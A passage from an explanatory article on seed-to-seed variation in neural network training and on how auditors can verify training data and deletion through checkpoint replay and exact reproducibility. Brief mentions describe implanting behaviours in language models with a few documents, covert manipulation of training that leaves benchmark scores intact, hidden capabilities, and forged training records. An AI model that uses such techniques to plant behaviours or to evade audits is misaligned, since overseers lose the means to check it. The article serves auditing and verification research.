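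The individual answers varied much more. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, so if two networks are chosen at random, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them gets it right. Errors on different images were almost independent across seeds, which gives a formula for the variance of test accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. It also implies that for about 420 of the 10,000 images, exactly one of two networks will be right. These differences nearly cancel, so the two networks' total scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

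Jordan also found exceptions. BERT-Large fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points in accuracy on new data, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Seeds also mattered more when the test data differed from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

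D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a reason to expect this. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. In the earlier example of digit images with an added pixel, a network that relied on the pixel could do as well on images with the pixel as one that relied on the digit's shape, but only the network that relied on shape would still work without the pixel.

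A model can also fail on new data because its training data are misleading, but then models trained with different seeds should fail in similar ways. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared seeds on altered inputs, unfamiliar data or particular groups of people. They report differences between seeds in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Their conclusion is compatible with Jordan's main result, because Jordan's networks performed nearly equally only on images like those they had trained on.

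Some properties can vary greatly between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which is whether a mathematical proof can show that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest values. The paper compares this with earlier results for ImageNet accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% across 50 seeds.

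Differences between seeds can also matter on familiar data if people use a model to make decisions about individuals. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models that estimate a patient's risk 100 times. In one experiment with simulated patients, they compared the effect of changing only the seed with the effect of drawing a new training set for each run. The table gives the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of a network's predictions, averaged over patients whose true risk is between 0.4 and 0.5:

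| Patients in the training set | New training set each time | New seed only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 |
| 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With 500 patients, the seed's effect was less than a third as large as that of new data, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. With 5,000 patients, it was 60% as large, mainly because the effect of new data had shrunk. More training data therefore made the predictions more stable overall, but the choice of seed accounted for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

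The networks' average accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points between seeds. But for patients with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6, close to the decision threshold of 0.53, two networks with different seeds gave different decisions 8% of the time when trained on 500 patients and 11% when trained on 5,000.

Predictions can vary widely between seeds without changing the decision. Miller and Blume also used data from a clinical trial of heart-attack patients, with a decision threshold of a 7% risk of death within 30 days. Predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but their estimates often stayed above the threshold with every seed.

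### Effects of data that repeat

Some effects are much larger than the scatter between seeds. In the worked example, one document shifts an output by 0.02. If $k$ similar documents each cause the same shift and their effects add, the number of runs needed per condition falls from 200 to $200/k^2$. With ten such documents, two runs per condition would be enough.

Nautiyal found a repeatable effect in an earlier version of the "QZXBT" experiment, where the bonus continued throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the share of responses showing the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not measurably change the share on any seed, though 20 test prompts could not show a change smaller than 0.05. In Nautiyal's main experiment, the scores meant to identify such rollouts gave inconsistent results. A cause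 can therefore have a repeatable effect even when attribution methods don't identify it reliably.

In 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that a small and nearly constant number of documents can implant a behaviour in language models of different sizes. Models of different sizes can't have the same weights, so the effect can't depend on training reaching one particular set of weights.

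These documents all taught the same narrow behaviour, which is probably why so few were enough. An ordinary document may have no lasting effect of this kind. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect what GPT-2 had learned from a single replacement text.

### Does Adam make findings less repeatable?

None of these studies compares Adam with SGD on the same task, so they can't show whether the choice of optimiser affects how well a finding holds for the next run. Panda and colleagues used Adam for their image classifiers, and Nautiyal doesn't name the optimiser. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks and those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues used SGD with momentum, and Miller and Blume trained their neural networks with SGD, so large differences between individual answers also occur without Adam.

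Miller and Blume's results show that an optimiser can create variation by itself. They trained a logistic regression model using both SGD and a method that has no random steps. With 5,000 patients and fixed training data, the second method gave identical predictions every time. With SGD, the predictions for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 covered a range of 0.105. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so this variation can't come from runs reaching different minima.

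Adam's bias correction may affect how repeatable fine-tuning is. Jordan cites Mosbach and colleagues, who recommend stabilising the fine-tuning of BERT-Large with bias correction, warmup, and longer training at a lower learning rate. At the default betas, a parameter with a steady gradient moves by one learning rate per step with the correction. Without it, the parameter would move by 3.2 learning rates on the first step and by about 6.6 around the twelfth. The instability may therefore come partly from early steps that are too large, which a developer can avoid while still using Adam.

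To find out whether Adam makes attribution less repeatable, researchers would need to measure both the average effect of removing data and how much that effect varies between seeds, with each optimiser tuned separately. If Adam doubled both, a developer would still need the same number of runs to detect the effect.

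## What does this sensitivity mean for auditing a trained model?

Sensitivity to training data is a minor problem for an auditor who only tests a finished model, because its weights no longer change. It matters much more when the audit depends on a second training run. Suppose a language model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and an auditor suspects that a forum post in the training data is responsible. The auditor could ask four different questions:

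| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give the dangerous answer? | The finished model |
| Did the declared data and procedure produce this model? | Records of the training run, and hardware to repeat parts of it |
| Did the forum post cause the answer? | At least one run without the post |
| Has the developer removed the effect of the post? | Several runs without the post, or a record of how the developer removed it |

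### Testing the finished model

If 300 varied prompts about doses produce no dangerous answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate on similar prompts is below about 1%. This result holds however sensitive the training was, but only for the weights the auditor tested. If the developer retrains the model with the same recipe but a new seed, the auditor has to repeat the test.

The auditor also has to test the behaviour in question, because average scores can hide it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company that trains a model for a client and secretly manipulates the training. The manipulation could change chosen predictions while barely changing average benchmark performance.

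In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that testing a model from the outside can miss capabilities that its developer has hidden. An auditor who knows the training data can choose better tests, for example by looking for dangerous skills the model could have learned from it. But the developer could misreport the data, so the auditor needs a way to check the report.

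### Replaying parts of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a check, originally so that developers could prove that they had trained a model themselves. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of the data. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes.
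2. A verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each pair, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and trains for $k$ steps on the recorded batches.
4. The verifier accepts the segment if the resulting weights are within a set tolerance of the second checkpoint.

The tolerance is necessary because honest replays can give slightly different weights. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is too small to register, but equals 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and different types split them differently.

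Training can amplify these differences, so short segments of a run are much easier to check than long ones. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same initial weights and batches. The distance between the two sets of final weights was 95.5% of the distance between two independently trained networks. When they replayed single steps, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance.

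The second figure looks more impressive than it is. A single step moves the weights very little compared with the distance between two independent networks, so a checkpoint that nobody had trained at all could also have a small error on this scale. Later methods therefore compare the error with the movement during the segment. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use

$$e = \frac{\|\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{end}}\|}{\|\hat\theta - \theta_{\text{start}}\|}$$

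where $\hat\theta$ is the result of the replay and the other two sets of weights come from the developer's checkpoints. If the replay moves the weights by 2 and ends 0.02 away from the saved result, the error is 0.01. If the developer saved the same weights twice without training, it is 1.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues trained small networks with Adam and replayed 50-step segments. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the verifier found when replaying a run of their own. For convolutional networks, whose operations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerances were between 0.05 and 0.84. The check still rejected every run in which 10% or more of the training labels were wrong, because the wrong labels affected every segment. But a tolerance of 0.84 is too loose to reveal a small change. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, replacing one text changed the gradient of its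 batch by only about 2%.

### How many segments should a verifier check?

If a share $s$ of the segments is wrong and the verifier would recognise any of them, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen segments miss them all is at most

$$(1-s)^k$$

Here $k$ is the number of segments, whatever their length. If 10% of the segments are wrong, replaying 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong segment. In a run of 100,000 steps, that is 29% of the run if each segment has 1,000 steps, but 2.9% if each has 100. Short segments therefore reduce both the rounding error and the computation needed for the check, but the developer has to save more checkpoints.

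A verifier looking for one forum post must replay much more of the run. Only one segment has been altered, so to have a 95% chance of replaying it, the verifier must replay 95% of the run, however long the segments are.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a test that takes less compute than replaying segments and can help to choose which ones to replay. Language models usually have a lower loss on text they have just trained on, so the loss on a declared batch should fall at the next checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data this way, together with checks on the order of the data, takes about 1.3% of the compute of the original run. The test can reveal that the developer didn't train on some of the declared data, but it can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. It also can't show that a text caused an answer.

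### Why the checkpoints must include Adam's moments

The checkpoints in Jia and colleagues' log contain only weights. That is enough to replay plain SGD if the verifier also has the batches and settings. With Adam, a replay that starts mid-run also needs $m$, $v$ and the step count.

If the verifier has only the weights and restarts Adam with both moments at zero, the first step is full-sized even for weights that were barely moving in the original run. An honest developer could therefore fail the check. Running a few extra steps before the check wouldn't recover the original moments, because old gradients fade from $v$ slowly.

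A checkpoint stored in 32-bit numbers takes 4 bytes per parameter for the weights alone, or 12 bytes with both optimiser moments. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 4 GB or 12 GB. Over 100,000 steps, saving the larger checkpoint every 1,000 steps takes 1.2 TB, and saving it every 100 steps takes 12 TB.

Developers don't have to keep all of this permanently. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues propose that the developer publish a hash of each epoch's checkpoints, then keep only the segments that a random draw selects for checking. In their tests, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Su and colleagues save evidence, which for AdamW includes the optimiser's state, only at the ends of long segments. With segments of 2,000 steps, their method used about 2,000 times less storage than saving every step, and none of the manipulations they tested passed. They compare gradients instead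 of weights, because clipping and other parts of the update can hide differences in the weights.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check updates while training continues. Their system records short codes for the weights, the optimiser's state and the data at every update, and replays a random sample of updates. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The record also lets a verifier check whether the training data included a particular text.

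None of these methods is proof against fraud, and researchers have found ways to construct false records that pass some replay checks.

### Making the replay exact

If the replay gives exactly the same numbers as the original run, the verifier needs no tolerance for numerical differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact replay across three types of graphics processor. With ordinary training, repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types diverged.

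In this method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Their processors' results are normally so close that they round to the same number. Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way to round and the auditor copies the decision. GPT-2 and ResNet-50 needed at most about 25 such corrections per step. Since the trainer can't predict which decisions the auditor will need, the log for GPT-2 still took about 20 MB per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

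The two parties can then compare hashes of their checkpoints instead of the weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 16,384 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons identify the segment where the runs separated. The auditor has to repeat the entire run to do this, but can recompute Adam's moments along the way.

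Sensitivity helps an auditor who can replay the training run exactly. An undeclared text almost certainly changes at least one digit of the weights, so the hashes of the original and replayed weights no longer match. A check that allows small differences could miss the change.

A newer approach fixes the order of every addition, so that different processors give the same result without a rounding log. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that does this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained with RepOps from start to finish. According to its developers, anyone can repeat any step of pre-training exactly, even on an ordinary computer. The main matrix operations were several times slower than in standard training, although this figure also includes the effect of a different number format.

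### What do developers publish?

OPEN-1B's developers released the complete pre-training data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Few other projects publish this much. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released checkpoints and the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models. The Allen Institute for AI has published training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. These records let outsiders study how the models developed, but replaying the training exactly also requires the optimiser's state and matching software and hardware.

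The summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires is far less detailed. Developers of general-purpose models use the European Commission's 2025 template to describe their main data sources and list the internet domains from which they collected the most text. They don't have to disclose individual documents, batch order or checkpoints. An auditor could learn from the summary that a forum was among the sources, but not whether a particular post was in the data or when the model trained on it.

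Most commercial developers would probably share detailed records only in confidence, if at all. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, assumed that developers wouldn't want to reveal their data, weights or settings. A trusted third party could do the replay for them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that an organisation that manages training data on the public's behalf could use a replay to check that a developer had trained only on that data.

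### Did the forum post cause the answer?

Even a perfect record of training shows only that the model trained on the post. To find out whether the post made a difference, the auditor has to rerun training without it. The auditor can start from a complete checkpoint saved just before the post appears, leave the post's place in the batch empty, and repeat the rest of training. If the post appears only once, 80% of the way through, this takes a fifth of the original computation.

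If the dangerous answer disappears, the model would not have given it in this run without the post. But the post's content may have mattered little, because removing almost any text can change an answer that was nearly tied with another. Speck and Shepard found that random characters moved GPT-2's weights about as far as meaningful prose did.

The auditor can check this by removing 19 other texts of the same length from the same batch, one at a time. If the answer also disappears in eight of those runs, the first result is only weak evidence that the post's content mattered. If the answer disappears only when the post is missing, the evidence is much stronger, because if all 20 texts were equally likely to be the one that mattered, there would be a 5% chance of it being the post. The 20 partial runs take as much computation as four complete training runs.

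An accurate attribution method could narrow down the candidates before the auditor repeats any training. To claim that the post would also affect the next model, the auditor would have to repeat the experiment with several seeds.

### Has the developer removed the data?

Because of this sensitivity, the distance between the developer's edited model and a model retrained without the post is a poor test of deletion. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, models that differed in one training text but had the same seed ended up 44% as far apart as models with different seeds. A limit on the distance could therefore accept a model that still contained the effect of the text and reject one that was retrained without it from a new seed.

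Even identical weights don't prove that the developer deleted anything. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues this from the fact that different datasets can produce the same model. For example, if a model has one weight and training sets it to the mean of the data, the numbers 4, 5 and 6 give the same weight as 4 and 6. Nobody can tell from the weight whether the 5 was in the data. The paper concludes that an auditor can only check which procedure the developer used.

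A stricter definition of deletion compares distributions of models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes the standard version, in which deletion is exact if the edited models have the same distribution as models retrained without the data. This makes variation between seeds part of the comparison instead of an error. In practice, an auditor would compare a few relevant outputs, such as the loss on the deleted post or how often the model gives the dangerous answer.

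Suppose the auditor retrains 20 models without the post, and the edited model has a lower loss on the post than any of them. If the edited model came from the same distribution as the others, the chance of this would be only 1 in 21, so some effect of the post probably remains. A loss in the middle of the range would be reassuring, but the post could still affect other outputs.

Retraining even a few large models may be too expensive. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* also says that tests that depend on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a test of statistical independence that doesn't require retraining.

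If the developer will continue training, deletion should cover Adam's moments as well as the model's weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) therefore requires an exact deletion to reproduce the optimiser's state too. Its method deletes data by replaying the training run from a log of the examples, random seed and learning rate for every small batch.

Editing the optimiser's state may not remove the effect of deleted data. *Form and Function* (2026) tested this with o-LBFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from a limited number of recent steps. Editing its memory didn't reliably recreate the state that training without the deleted data would have produced. Replaying enough recent steps worked better. In one test with randomly chosen deletions, making the replay five times as long reduced the error in the state from about 205 to 0.007. Adam keeps a different kind of memory, so these numbers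 don't apply to it. But its moments also depend on the weights at earlier steps, so subtracting the deleted example's own gradients from $m$ and $v$ would leave its effect on later gradients in place.

### Does sensitivity make these audits impractical?

A sceptic could argue that if tiny changes in the data can lead to a different model, nobody can reliably connect a model's behaviour with its training data. Others could argue that developers can control the randomness by keeping good records and measure what remains by repeating training runs.

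For questions about what happened in one training run, the second view is more convincing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem. Its main evidence comes from running models that are already trained. One set of changes made an 8-billion-parameter model give identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, but reduced its speed by about 61.5%. Later work cut the slowdown to about 34%. OPEN-1B is more direct evidence for pre-training, though at a much smaller scale than current commercial models.

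Records don't reduce the differences between seeds, so the sceptic has a stronger case when an audit concerns the effect of one document on future models. The earlier example required 200 runs with the document and 200 without it, and no developer would pre-train a large language model 400 times to investigate one forum post. Audits of large groups of similar documents are more realistic, because they may need only a few runs. An auditor could also study a smaller model or only the fine-tuning stage, but the result might not apply to the full model.

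Before training begins, the developer has to arrange to record the order of the batches and save a checkpoint with Adam's moments, because an auditor can't reliably reconstruct either the order or the moments from the finished weights.
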